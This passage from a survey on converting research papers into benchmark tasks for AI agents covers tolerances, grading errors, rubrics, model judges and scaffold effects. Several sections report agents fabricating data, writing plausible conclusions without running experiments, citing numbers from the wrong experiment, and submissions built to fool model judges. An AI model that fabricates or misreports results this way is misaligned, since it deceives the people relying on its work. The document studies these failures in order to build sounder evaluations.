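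| Rule | What the builder needs | Range accepted around 0.815 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% prediction interval (Siegel and colleagues) | Three runs | 0.800 to 0.830 for the runs above | The width depends on very few runs |
| 5% relative margin (Kim and colleagues) | One run | 0.774 to 0.856 | It is unrelated to the actual variation |
| Author's tolerance (Ye and colleagues) | An author's judgement | 0.810 to 0.820 if the author allows 0.005 | It is hard to check and to scale |

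The first two rules also don't account for what an agent would score without doing the work. Even an interval of 1.5 points either side of 83.0% would accept a slightly lucky run with the old loss. A builder who knows the old method's score can check for this, and average several runs or choose a different measure if the old method's range of scores overlaps the accepted interval.

### When three runs agree exactly

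If all three runs give 0.8137, the standard deviation and the half-width of the interval are both zero, so the grader accepts only 0.8137. An agent that rounds to 0.814 fails. An agent that runs everything correctly on a different processor and gets 0.8137000001 also fails.

Most questions in CORE-Bench, 164 of them, had answers that did not change between runs, although some of those answers were words. The grading formula therefore worked worse for these stable results than for the few noisy ones. Adding a small minimum tolerance and accepting correctly rounded answers fixes this.

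Three identical runs don't prove a result is stable, either. One CORE-Bench question asks which line in a plot is highest at a certain point. The builders got the same answer three times, but two later runs showed it could change. An answer that changes in one run out of five will look stable in three runs about half the time.

### The correction of December 2025

In late November 2025, the Princeton team that maintains CORE-Bench published a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the hardest level with the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini then told the team that the same model did far better with Claude Code. The team confirmed a score of 78% with the original grading, as Sayash Kapoor (2025) reports in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, posted on 3 December.

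Carlini had also found grading errors. In some tasks the reference runs gave identical results, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by tiny rounding effects. In others the question was vague, and the grader rejected answers based on a reasonable reading of it. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks by hand and marked them all correct. It removed a ninth task because the code downloads a dataset from a link that no longer works. These changes raised the score to 95%.

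The percentages correspond to 35 of 45 tasks before the correction and 42 of 44 after it. The number of correct tasks rose by seven, not eight, so perhaps one of the eight had already counted as correct. In one of the two real failures that remained, the agent could not resolve a conflict between software packages, and in the other it picked out the wrong results.

The builders had missed these errors for more than a year because the early agents rarely got far enough to trigger them. The best agent in 2024 scored 21% and often got stuck installing software. An agent that could really solve about a fifth of the tasks would have solved only about two of the eight affected ones, and those two wrongly graded answers would have been hidden among some 37 failures. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code had only ten failures, and the grader caused most of them.

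Stronger agents also found solutions the builders had not expected. Kapoor writes that Opus 4.5 often used a slightly different but valid technique, which the automatic grader marked wrong. He concludes that automatic grading was adequate for about the first 80% of the benchmark, but the last 20% needed checking by hand. Builders can't wait for a strong agent before releasing a task, but they can recheck the remaining failures whenever a new model does much better.

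### What replaced it

The correction led the team to declare CORE-Bench Hard solved. The team had kept a private test set, based on other papers, to use once an agent passed 80%, and Kapoor announced that they would now open it. In June 2026, Nadgir and colleagues published two successors, CORE-Bench v1.1 and CORE-Bench OOD. CORE-Bench OOD has 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. It may be the private set, because its first 30 candidate tasks date from the time of the original benchmark, but Nadgir and colleagues don't describe it that way.

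To make v1.1, they used language models to search the records of agents' runs for suspicious passes and failures, and then checked the flagged cases and all the failures by hand. They found errors in 15 of the 45 original tasks.

| Kind of error | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer | 1 | The question asks for the highest value on an axis, but the stored answer is the lowest |
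| Faulty or vague question | 3 | The question asks for the best accuracy on a test dataset without naming the dataset |
| Grading error | 7 | The code writes an accuracy in full to a text file and rounds it in a figure, but the grader accepts only the rounded value |
| Unsolvable task | 4 | The code needs a dataset that is no longer online |

In 20 tasks, four of which also had errors, an agent could get the answer without reproducing anything. In one, it only had to count certain rows in a data file supplied with the code. Of the 45 tasks, 31 needed changes. Nadgir and colleagues removed 16, edited 15 and added 10 new ones, which left 39. The December correction had caught only some of the faults because the team had looked mainly at correct answers that the grader rejected. A high score gives people little reason to look for wrong answers that the grader accepts.

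The new grader adds a small margin at each end of the prediction interval and accepts an unrounded answer when the reference is rounded. Some questions now have several accepted answers. For one statistical test, the code prints three different p-values and the question does not specify which one, so the grader accepts all three.

Scores remained close to the maximum. The best agent solved all 39 tasks in v1.1, and two agents solved all 19 in OOD. Corrected grading made the scores more trustworthy, but the tasks were still too easy to separate the best agents.

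### The scaffold effect

The jump from 42% to 78% came from changing the scaffold alone, but Claude Code did not help every model. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% with CORE-Agent and 42% with Claude Code. Kapoor suggests the difference may be because Anthropic tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or because CORE-Agent's detailed hints helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

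Nadgir and colleagues tested three models on v1.1, each with three scaffolds. One was the developer's own scaffold, which is Claude Code for the two Claude models and OpenAI's Codex CLI for GPT-5.4. Another was OpenCode, an open-source alternative.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Developer's own scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% | 82.1% |
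| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% | 84.6% |

CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Opus 4.6 and by far the worst for GPT-5.4. The comparison isn't quite even, because CORE-Agent had up to five hours per task while the others had 45 minutes, and the models' reasoning settings varied. With Opus 4.5, the gap between CORE-Agent and Claude Code was 8 points, compared with 36 in December. The tasks and grading had changed since then, so the scaffold may explain only part of the original gap.

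The run records suggest that scaffolds matter partly because they affect whether agents fix the authors' code or rewrite it. Agents that found the cause of an error and fixed it succeeded 95% of the time, while those that abandoned the authors' code and rewrote it succeeded 68% of the time. The difference was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both, so it probably isn't just that harder tasks lead to more rewriting. Agents using Codex CLI made direct fixes in 82% of cases, compared with 49% for those using CORE-Agent.

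Even a new version of the same scaffold can change a score. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher with one version of Codex CLI than with a later one, which ran fewer commands and stopped sooner.

A task that one agent fails may still be sound, which makes it harder for a builder to find broken tasks. Opus 4.5 got the same score with CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved every task with at least one scaffold, which is good evidence that all 39 are solvable.

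### Tests on removed code

When a task asks an agent to replace a function removed from a paper's code, the grader can either run the whole experiment and compare the final numbers or test the function by itself. Kim and colleagues chose the first method for AutoExperiment. They replaced each chosen function with a line that stops the program, and used only functions whose removal caused an error. The agent gets the rest of the repository, the commands that run the experiments, and the paper with its numerical results removed. It has to write the missing function, run the commands and report the numbers. The reference numbers come from running the same commands with the original code.

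Tasks with one missing function have about six such tests on average, and the agent must pass them all. Some of the experiments were slow, so Kim and colleagues shortened them, for example by training for fewer steps. They then graded 92 attempts with both the short and the full versions. About 96% of the attempts that passed the short version also passed the full one. Any builder who shortens an experiment could run the same check.

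Pass rates drop steeply as more functions go missing, but much of the drop could come simply from having to get every function right. The best agent passes 36.5% of the time with one function missing. If it had that same chance of writing each function correctly, independently of the others, it would pass 13% of the time with two missing, not far above its actual 9.6%, and less than 1% of the time with five missing. So the results don't show that writing a whole method requires a different kind of skill from writing its parts.

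When one function was missing, access to the paper made little difference. An agent running on GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the tasks with the paper and 34.1% without it. It could often work out the function from the surrounding code. When four functions were missing, the agent failed every task without the paper. A builder who wants to test whether an agent can turn a paper into code therefore has to remove enough of the repository that the agent can't infer the method from the remaining code.

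*SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests a single function in isolation. Its 100 tasks come from 36 papers on natural language processing, all published in 2024. The agent gets the paper's description of an algorithm, the name and inputs of the function to write, and access to the repository and the cited papers. The grader runs the new function on ten test cases and passes it only if every output matches that of the original authors' version.

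A comparison this strict works only if the function always gives the same output for the same input. Setting the same random seed is not enough, because two correct functions may use the random numbers in different orders. After rewriting each repository to put the algorithm in its own function, Xiang and colleagues therefore removed all randomness from the code. This work took about 12 hours per paper, or more than 400 hours for the whole set.

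The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 39% of the tasks with all the tools. It passed 7% with only the description and the function's inputs, 5% when it could also search the paper and its references, and 32% when it could instead search the repository and the web and test its code. As in AutoExperiment, the surrounding code helped much more than the paper. These scores are for models from early 2025, and current agents would probably score far higher.

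Xiang and colleagues also had the models label each step of their code with a comment, and used GPT-4o to match these steps to the original algorithm. Even without tools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.74 out of 1 for this match, although only 7% of its functions passed their tests. Xiang and colleagues conclude that models understand the algorithms but struggle to implement them. However, the tests are stricter, since a single wrong detail can fail all ten, while a rough description of a step can earn credit in the matching.

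LMR-Bench, another benchmark from 2025, has 28 tasks from 23 papers on language modelling. It also removes functions from repositories and runs unit tests, which are short programs that each check one piece of code. A language model also judges whether the code is correct.

### Correct code that fails and wrong code that passes

A test written around the authors' code can reject a correct alternative. Suppose the invented paper defines the new loss for a single image but doesn't explain how to combine the values for a batch. The authors' function returns the average, and an agent's function returns the sum. With a suitable learning rate, both can train the same classifier, but the agent's function fails every test. An agent can also fail by following the paper where the code differs from it, as with the network layer whose code contains a sigmoid that the paper never mentions. Xiang and colleagues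 recorded such conflicts and gaps for each task and attribute many of the failures to them.

Software engineering tasks have had the same problem. SWE-bench is a widely used set of programming tasks based on real bug reports, in which an agent's repair must pass tests the agent can't see. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that some tests in the original set were so specific that they could reject correct repairs, and that others covered only one reading of a vague description. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the problems and filter out faulty ones.

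Wrong code can pass if the tests don't exercise the faulty part. Suppose the new loss has a cap that matters only for images the classifier gets badly wrong. If none of the ten test cases includes such an image, a function without the cap passes them all. Comparing final results can miss larger mistakes, because many changes to a function barely affect the trained model's accuracy. Kim and colleagues confirmed that the experiment fails when a function is missing, but a wrong function may still let it run and produce a number within 5% of the reference.

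Widening the tolerance fails less correct code but passes more wrong code. A builder can reduce both errors by testing the grader on code already known to be correct or wrong. For the invented paper, the wrong versions might include the old loss and the new loss without its cap. If either passes, the tests need an input that distinguishes it from the correct version. The builder can also have someone write the function from the paper alone. If that version is sound but fails, either the test is too strict or the instructions are missing a detail, such as whether to return an average or a sum.

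## Grading with rubrics and model judges

Comparing numbers or running tests works when the builder knows in advance what the agent will submit. In a replication task, the agent writes a whole repository from the paper's description, and different agents organize their functions and output files differently. Grading only the final accuracy would also give no credit for a correct loss function if the training script crashed. Builders therefore use a rubric, a list or tree of requirements that a person or a model judge marks one at a time.

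### PaperBench's tree of requirements

In PaperBench, the agent submits its code with a script that runs every experiment. Starace and colleagues copy the submission to a fresh machine and run the script for up to 12 hours before grading it. This lets them distinguish results the code produced from results the agent typed into a file.

The root of each rubric is a general requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions. The next level has an item for each contribution, and these items split further until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. These final items, called leaves, come in three types, and the judge marks only the leaves as met or not met.

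| Leaf type | What the judge checks | Main evidence | Example from the invented paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | Whether the code appears to implement something correctly | Source code | The code computes the new loss as the paper defines it |
| Execution | Whether the script carried out a particular step | Source code and the log of the run | The script trained the classifier five times with the new loss |
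| Result match | Whether the output agrees with a result in the paper | The log and the files written during the run | The new loss raises accuracy by about 1.8 points |

If a rubric had only result leaves, most attempts would score close to zero and the score could not show gradual progress, even though matching every result is in principle enough to replicate the paper. Code leaves alone would be unreliable, since a judge often can't tell whether code is correct without running it.

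Each item also has a weight for its importance relative to the other items under the same parent. The weight doesn't depend on how hard the item is. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, and the same calculation repeats up to the root. A small rubric for the invented paper might look like this:

| Branch and its weight | Leaf | Leaf weight | Met? | Branch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
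| Implementation (1) | The formula for the new loss is correct | 3 | Yes | 0.75 |
| | The code averages the loss over each batch | 1 | No | |
| Training (1) | Five runs with the old loss finish | 1 | Yes | 0.50 |
| | Five runs with the new loss finish | 1 | No | |
| Results (2) | The new loss raises accuracy by about 1.8 points | 3 | No | 0.25 |
| | The old loss reaches about 81.2% | 1 | Yes | |

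The score at the root is

(1 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.25) / (1 + 1 + 2) = 0.4375,

or about 44%. If the builder had given the double weight to the implementation instead of the results, the same submission would have scored 56%. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that other rubrics for the same paper could be just as valid. A PaperBench score therefore depends partly on what the builders and the paper's author considered important.

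The tree also doesn't record which leaves depend on each other. The judge doesn't read the source code when it grades a result leaf, so a submission can get credit for a number from a faulty experiment and lose credit only on the separate leaf for the code. Starace and colleagues suggest that future rubrics could specify these dependencies.

### The size and cost of the rubrics

The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves, of which 3,674 concern code, 4,076 execution and only 566 results. The smallest rubric has 69 leaves, and the largest, for a paper on neural networks that solve physics equations, has 1,963, almost a quarter of the total. Every paper counts equally in the overall score, so the thousands of leaves make each paper's score more detailed, but the benchmark is still a sample of 20 papers.

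Two research engineers drafted the rubric for each paper and revised it through several rounds of internal review. One of the paper's authors then checked it under a formal agreement, often over several more rounds. Each rubric took several weeks, including many tens of hours of work. Starace and colleagues also found it hard to train others to write rubrics to their standard.

Grading an attempt by hand took tens of hours, though the cost comparison assumed 12 hours at $100 an hour. Even at 12 hours each, grading three attempts at all 20 papers would take 720 hours for each agent tested.

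### Testing the judge

Starace and colleagues built a model judge. For each leaf of the rubric, it receives the paper, its authors' clarifications, the requirement and the relevant files from the submission. If the files don't all fit in the model's input, the judge ranks them by relevance and reads only the highest-ranked ones.

PaperBench tested its judge on JudgeEval, a dataset of partial replications of five papers, four from the benchmark and one from its development set. Some replications were written from scratch, and others were modified versions of the original authors' code. People graded every leaf, and the test measured how well each model's marks agreed with theirs. The table gives F1 scores, the measure used earlier for AxCell, averaged over the papers.

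| Judge model | All leaves | Code | Execution | Results | Cost per submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | None |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |

PaperBench uses o3-mini as its judge because it was almost as good as o1 for less than a tenth of the cost. Its accuracy was 83%, so it disagreed with the human grader on about one in six leaf criteria in the rubric.

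The effect on a submission's score depends on whether the errors cancel out. Suppose all leaves have equal weight and the judge wrongly marks 17% of the met requirements and 17% of the unmet ones. A submission that truly meets 20% of the requirements would score

0.20 × 0.83 + 0.80 × 0.17 = 0.30.

Suppose a model judge gets one in six of a rubric's leaf criteria wrong, and is equally likely to err on criteria that are met and criteria that are not. A submission that truly meets 80% of the criteria would score about 70%, and one that meets 20% would score about 30%. The judge would still rank the two correctly, but the gap between them would shrink from 60 points to 40. Averaging over more criteria would make the scores steadier but not more accurate.

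An F1 of 0.83 is thus good enough to rank agents whose scores are far apart, especially over 20 papers, but not to treat 30% as the exact share of a paper that an agent replicated or to rely on the mark for any single leaf. The F1 was also measured on only five papers, assuming the human grades were perfect. It doesn't cover submissions written to fool the judge, which matters if developers use the judge's score as a training reward.

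Starace and colleagues tried two ways to cut the cost further. One was a version of the benchmark called Code-Dev, which grades only the code leaves and never runs the submission. Grading costs about $10 per submission, but o1's scores on Code-Dev and the full benchmark were only weakly correlated (0.48). The other was to merge the lower levels of the tree and have the judge give each merged item a partial score. This cut the cost tenfold on one submission with little loss of accuracy, but it worked poorly in some other cases.

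### PaperBench scores in 2025

In the first tests, each agent had up to 12 hours per paper and one GPU, and could not visit blocked websites. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 21.0%, o1 13.2%, and the other four models less than 10%. Most models stopped early, often because they treated the task as finished. A second scaffold prevented them from stopping and told them to take one step at a time. It raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude's to 16.1%. With 36 hours instead of 12, o1 reached 26.0%.

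Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning. Three people attempted each of four papers, and after a week only the best attempt at each paper continued. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The comparison favours the humans, since it sets the best of three people against o1's average and the humans could use AI assistants. But the humans' scores kept rising with time, whereas o1 made most of its progress in the first hour.

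With the first scaffold, Claude earned 35.4% of the available credit on code leaves, 1.8% on execution leaves and 0.7% on result leaves. The best human attempts earned 72.4%, 20.4% and 8.9%, so even the humans matched few of the papers' results in the time they had. Most of the agents' credit came from code leaves, which the model judge grades least reliably. The agents' scripts ran for an average of only 5.5 minutes, so most can't have repeated much of the papers' experiments.

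These scores are out of date, but the difference between the leaf types is still a reason to report each type separately. A single average can hide the fact that a repository full of plausible code produces no results.

### EXP-Bench and the effect of requiring everything

PaperBench gives partial credit all the way up its rubric tree. For EXP-Bench, Kon and colleagues report both partial credit and how often an agent gets everything right.

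First, a model checks the agent's logs for signs that the agent opened the paper, used the repository's version history or fabricated data. A judge running on o3-mini then compares the attempt with the reference answer and gives three scores. The design score is the share of design criteria the attempt meets, such as naming the correct variables. The implementation score is the share of required code steps it contains, and the conclusion score measures agreement with the paper's finding. Separately, a program runs the agent's code in a clean container to check whether it works and produces the expected output.

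The table shows the two best combinations, both of which used OpenHands, an open-source coding scaffold.

| Measure | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 18.4% | 16.0% |
| Implementation | 20.3% | 35.0% |
| Code runs | 15.0% | 33.2% |
| Conclusion | 21.0% | 13.4% |
| Design, implementation and conclusion all correct | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| All correct, and the code runs | 0.5% | 0.4% |

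Part of the drop comes from replacing partial credit with a strict pass. The HEAL task has 14 implementation requirements. If every task had 14 and an agent met three of them each time, it would average 21% for implementation under partial credit without fully implementing any task.

The rest of the drop comes from combining the parts. If o3-mini's first four scores were independent chances of getting each part entirely right, the chance of getting all four right would be

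0.184 × 0.203 × 0.150 × 0.210 = 0.0012,

or about 0.1%. The actual rate was higher, probably because an agent that understands a task tends to do well on several parts at once. But 0.5% represents only about two of the 420 attempts whose code the evaluators ran, and Claude's 0.4% represents one of 235. These counts are too small to rank the two models.

Kon and colleagues also averaged the scores over all agents, adding the conditions one by one. The average was 20.6% with only the log check, 3.7% after they also required a correct design and conclusion, 0.4% after they added a correct implementation, and 0.2% after they required the code to run. The last condition made little difference because few attempts were left by then.

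It makes sense to combine the parts because a correct conclusion and working code are each weak evidence on their own. The OpenHands agents often wrote a plausible answer without running the experiment, and a program with placeholder data can run perfectly. But the strict score can be unfair. In the HEAL task, an agent would fail outright for not saving the unneeded pictures. A builder who wants a strict pass could limit it to the requirements that the conclusion depends on and give partial credit for the others.

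### The same effect with stronger agents

An agent can meet most of the requirements and still not earn a strict pass. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to suggest follow-up studies to 15 of their own computational science papers. Nobody had published the follow-ups, so the tasks aren't replications, but the graders use a rubric in the PaperBench format that covers the integrity of the work, the completeness of the submitted files and the scientist's conditions for success.

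Nine agents each attempted all 15 tasks. GPT-6-Astra, the strongest, met 97.8% of the integrity criteria and 83.6% of the others. Yet none of the 135 submissions met every criterion.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the grades and counted about 18 integrity criteria and 61 others per submission, on average. If an agent meets each criterion independently with probability *p*, it meets all *n* of them with probability *pⁿ*. For GPT-6-Astra's integrity criteria, this gives 0.978¹⁸, or 67%, close to the 11 of 15 submissions (73%) that passed. For the other criteria, it gives 0.836⁶¹, which is practically zero.

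Lee and colleagues also report how often an agent meets at least 90% of the criteria in each group. GPT-6-Astra reached this threshold in 87% of its submissions for integrity, 53% for completeness and 27% for the scientist's conditions, while several weaker agents never reached it in any group. This threshold separates the agents much better than the strict one. The strict failures were partly due to inadequate documentation, since 128 submissions lacked an adequate version of a required file or record, such as a dated plan. But 83 submissions also missed scientific targets, so an easier threshold would not turn most of the failures into good research.

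### Generating the rubric from the paper

Because rubrics take so long to write, several teams have tried to generate them automatically. Starace and colleagues found that o1 was good at summarising papers but couldn't produce a reliable rubric from start to finish. Its drafts were also hard for people to review because rubrics are so complex.

*RePro* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) turns a paper into a list of pass-or-fail criteria in several steps. The system first extracts the paper's main components, then specific settings, and then searches paragraph by paragraph for anything it missed. It links each item to its source sentences and splits it into single facts, each labeled with the dataset or task to which it applies. It then removes duplicates and irrelevant facts, which reduces an average paper's list from 895 facts to 164 criteria. This final list, called the paper's "fingerprint",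 costs about $4 to generate.

The fingerprints recovered 79% of the leaves in PaperBench's expert rubrics. Most of the missing 21% relied on figures, which the system did not read, or on information outside the paper's main text, which probably includes the authors' clarifications in PaperBench's addenda. A better language model could learn to read the figures, but it couldn't recover details that aren't in the paper.

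Precision was 60%, so two in five generated criteria matched nothing in the expert rubric. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to definitions and formulas that the experts left out. Such criteria may be true but not worth any marks. The fingerprint also has no weights, so a grader that used it directly would count a basic definition as much as the paper's main result.

A fingerprint is more useful as a checklist for improving code. Zhou and colleagues' system writes a first version, checks it against the fingerprint and revises it. Its score on the Code-Dev version of PaperBench rose from 52.8% to 62.6% after four rounds of revision, then fell slightly in a fifth. AutoReproduce, which borrows code from related papers, scored 49.6% with the same model. These scores don't show that the code works, because Code-Dev never runs it. The grader was also o3-mini, the model that wrote the code.

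Lee and colleagues had each scientist describe the study and the conditions for success. Claude Opus 5 then drafted the instructions and the rubric, and the scientist corrected them line by line. The scientists made 112 edits across the 15 tasks. One draft criterion required the software option "bzeroflag=1". The scientist replaced it with the physical condition behind the option, that an isolated atom has zero energy. The draft would have penalised an agent that met this condition with different software. A model comparing the rubric with the paper could easily miss this problem, because the original wording was accurate.

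### Do experts agree with their own rubrics?

A rubric records what an expert expects before seeing any submissions. Lee and colleagues tested how well these expectations predict the expert's later opinion. They gave each scientist three AI-written papers on the scientist's topic, without naming the agents that wrote them. The scientists answered three questions about each paper, and the researchers split the answers into separate points. They checked whether the rubric covered each point and whether the model judge had reached the same verdict.

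| Question to the scientist | Points raised | Covered by the rubric | Covered, with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal of the follow-up? | 41 | 41 (100%) | 41 (100%) |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 125 (94%) | 104 (78%) |
| Is its quality or impact close to the original paper's? | 73 | 55 (75%) | 35 (48%) |

The rubrics worked very well for the question they were designed to answer, but much worse for scientific quality. In one case, a scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. The judge passed both of the rubric's criteria on this subject because the paper compared its method with several earlier ones, even though the comparisons didn't explain the motivation.

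The perfect result for the first question is less impressive because all the submissions failed under the strict rules and the test started from the scientists' criticisms. The test could reveal faults that the rubric missed, but it was much less likely to reveal criteria that the judge marked as failed and the scientist would have accepted. A fairer test would include some papers that the scientists considered successful.

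### Changing the judge

The official judge for these tasks is GPT-6-Astra, which is also one of the nine agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the submissions with Claude Opus 5.5, using the same instructions and rubrics. The two judges gave the same mark on 82.3% of the criteria, but both pass most criteria, so they would agree on about 64% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51.

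This moderate disagreement had a large effect on the strict integrity pass. The official judge passed 6 of the 30 submissions and the second judge passed 12. They reached different verdicts on eight submissions, seven of which only the second judge passed. The judges disagreed on 438 criteria in total. Nobody has checked these disagreements by hand, so the official judge may be too strict, the second may be too lenient, or both may be wrong in different places.

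The rankings were more stable than the pass rates. Both judges found the fewest integrity failures in the OpenAI agents' submissions, so the official judge's ranking doesn't simply reflect a preference for its own developer. The second judge was most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Its failure rate on integrity criteria was 8.6 percentage points lower than the official judge's for Anthropic's agents, and 2.2 points lower for OpenAI's. But the difference between developers could be due to chance, and the official judge had failed only 3.5% of the criteria for OpenAI's agents, which left little room for leniency. The judges also used different scaffolds and had access to different files, so the model may not be the only cause of their disagreement.

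A model judge can grade the same submission differently from one run to the next. Lee and colleagues had each model grade 52 submissions four times. GPT-6-Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. Claude was more consistent on individual criteria, but its inconsistencies more often affected a criterion that decided whether a submission passed, while GPT-6-Astra's more often affected submissions that had already failed. Lee and colleagues use a majority of four runs to reduce this random variation. A majority vote can't correct a judge that is too strict every time, so it is also worth regrading a sample with a different model.

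### Matching a number to the right experiment

Checking a result seems easier than judging the quality of an argument, and o3-mini did best on PaperBench's result leaves. But a number in an agent's files may belong to a different experiment from the one reported. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the follow-up papers and found 53 results without proper support. Of these, 47 were in the agent's files, but for another experiment, measure or run. One paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, and the only matching number was a running time of 1.57 seconds.

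A grader that only searches for the value would accept nearly all of these errors. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, accepted 19 of the 53. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a simple program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the result files. It accepted only 7 of the 53, but failed to confirm about half of the properly supported numbers.

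The two methods worked best together. On held-out data, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted were correctly supported. A builder could accept such numbers automatically and have a person check the rest. Failing the rest automatically would be a mistake, because 80 of the 126 results that the program could not confirm were correctly supported.

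## Turning a paper into a problem to improve on

An improvement task treats a paper's result as a score to beat and its method as one possible solution, whereas answer keys and rubrics measure how closely an agent's work agrees with the paper. For the invented loss-function paper, the agent could write another loss, prepare the images differently or try some other approach that isn't in the paper.

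The builder no longer needs a tolerance around 83.0% or a list of the method's required steps, but does have to decide which ways of beating that score are fair. An agent that used a classifier ten times larger would probably beat 83.0% without showing anything about loss functions.

### Removing the method by hand

For ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues took the repositories of five papers, removed each paper's method, and kept the data, the older methods and the evaluation code. The agent also gets a description of the goal and a results table with a blank row for its own results. The tasks have 39 sub-tasks in total, usually different datasets or settings, and each task has one primary sub-task. The agent can run the grading script at any time.

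The builders also put each withheld method back into its repository and confirmed that it came close to the reported scores. They can therefore use the reported score as the target, knowing that an agent could reach it with the task's code.

An agent's score is its result divided by the paper's. One task concerns continual learning, in which a model has to learn new classes of images without forgetting the old ones. The agent's best run reached an accuracy of 80.4%, compared with 88.0% in the paper, for a score of 0.91. That is worse than the strongest older method, which scores 0.99 and whose code the agent had from the start.

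The agent, which ran on GPT-5, made three attempts at each task, with 12 hours and $10 of model fees per attempt. It beat the strongest older method on the primary sub-task in only 1 of the 15 attempts. In that attempt, on a task about explaining predictions from time series, it also beat the paper's score of 0.463 with 0.589. In a separate test, Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the main idea of the withheld method. It still didn't beat the older methods, which suggests that this 2025 model had more trouble carrying out ideas than finding them.

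### Keeping only the problem, the dataset and the metric

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent no starting code. It reduces a paper to a problem, a dataset, a metric and the published score, which serves as the target. One task is to judge how similar two sentences are in meaning, using the SICK dataset. The metric is Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, and the published score is 0.854. The agent writes code that trains a model and predicts the similarity of the test pairs, and a script scores the predictions.

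These are nearly the same fields that AxCell was built to extract, and Lupidi and colleagues found their first candidates on the leaderboards of Papers with Code. This format is convenient because the builder doesn't need the paper's code, but it places few limits on how an agent beats the paper's result. The agents could use pretrained models from the internet, so one might beat a result from 2020 just by using a newer model.

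The benchmark has 20 tasks from 17 papers. Agents had up to 24 hours on one GPU and beat the published score on four of the tasks. The models tested included older ones such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so the result is a poor guide to how current agents would perform.

### How Scientist World builds a task

Lu and colleagues automate the whole conversion. Agents work on a shared folder in nine iterations: three by reproducers, three by designers, one by a packager and two by verifiers. The pipeline rotates among GPT, Claude, MiniMax and GLM models to avoid the blind spots of any one family. Each agent starts by checking how much the previous one actually finished.

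The reproducer describes the problem without naming the paper's method. It copies the reported numbers into a reference file, writes the evaluation code, and tests that code on trivial input such as random predictions. Then it implements the method. It starts with the smallest experiment that could support the paper's main claim and adds datasets or settings once that experiment works.

The designer writes rules that specify what to improve, what must stay fixed and which kinds of change are allowed. Lu and colleagues give the example of a paper about improving Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. An agent could get a better score by replacing Mamba with a transformer, without learning anything about how to improve Mamba. In the task about transformers without normalisation layers, the agent's model must stay within 5% of the reference model's size.

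The designer must not score a result by how close it is to the paper's, because the paper's own method would then score almost perfectly and a better method would lose marks. The designer also splits the evaluation into a visible part, which the agent can use while it works, and a hidden part, which is used for the final score.

The packager replaces files stored on the builders' machines with download scripts and confirms that a fresh copy of the folder runs. The verifier then looks for mistakes in the finished task. In the normalisation task, it found that the evaluation code loaded the model from the builders' reproduction, so it couldn't score a different method. The verifier rewrote the code to read a file of predictions, which any method can produce.

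### How RSI-Forge builds a task

Wang and colleagues use three agents for RSI-Forge and restrict what they can see.

| Agent | Job | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Writes the task, the starting solution, the code that generates the data, and the evaluator; tries out the paper's method; sets a target score | None of the task's materials are withheld |
| Reviewer | Checks that the instructions are clear and the evaluator measures the right thing; requests repairs | Works in a separate session from the author |
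| Reproducer | Implements the paper's method under the same rules and computing budget as the agents that will attempt the task | Cannot see the author's version of the method, the construction history, the test data or the target score |

The reproducer's result on the hidden test set becomes the score to beat. The author's own version isn't used for this because the author could have fitted it to the test data, even unintentionally. The reproducer also tests the instructions, because it has to produce a working solution from the paper and the materials that later agents will get. Of the accepted tasks, 79% needed at least one repair, and 21% needed one at the reproduction stage.

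In the main run, all three agents used Claude Opus 5, so they could misread a paper in the same way. Scientist World reduces that risk by rotating models, but its later agents start from the earlier agents' code and may keep their assumptions too. Wang and colleagues did not test how much each role contributes.

The two projects also differ in their hidden tests. Wang and colleagues require the test set to differ from the development set in a specific condition, such as simulation settings. In the normalisation task, Lu and colleagues' designer alternated the images in each class between the visible and hidden parts. This can expose a method fitted to particular images, but not one that works only on those 50 classes. The designer recorded this weakness and noted that holding out whole classes would need a larger dataset.

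### What a task costs

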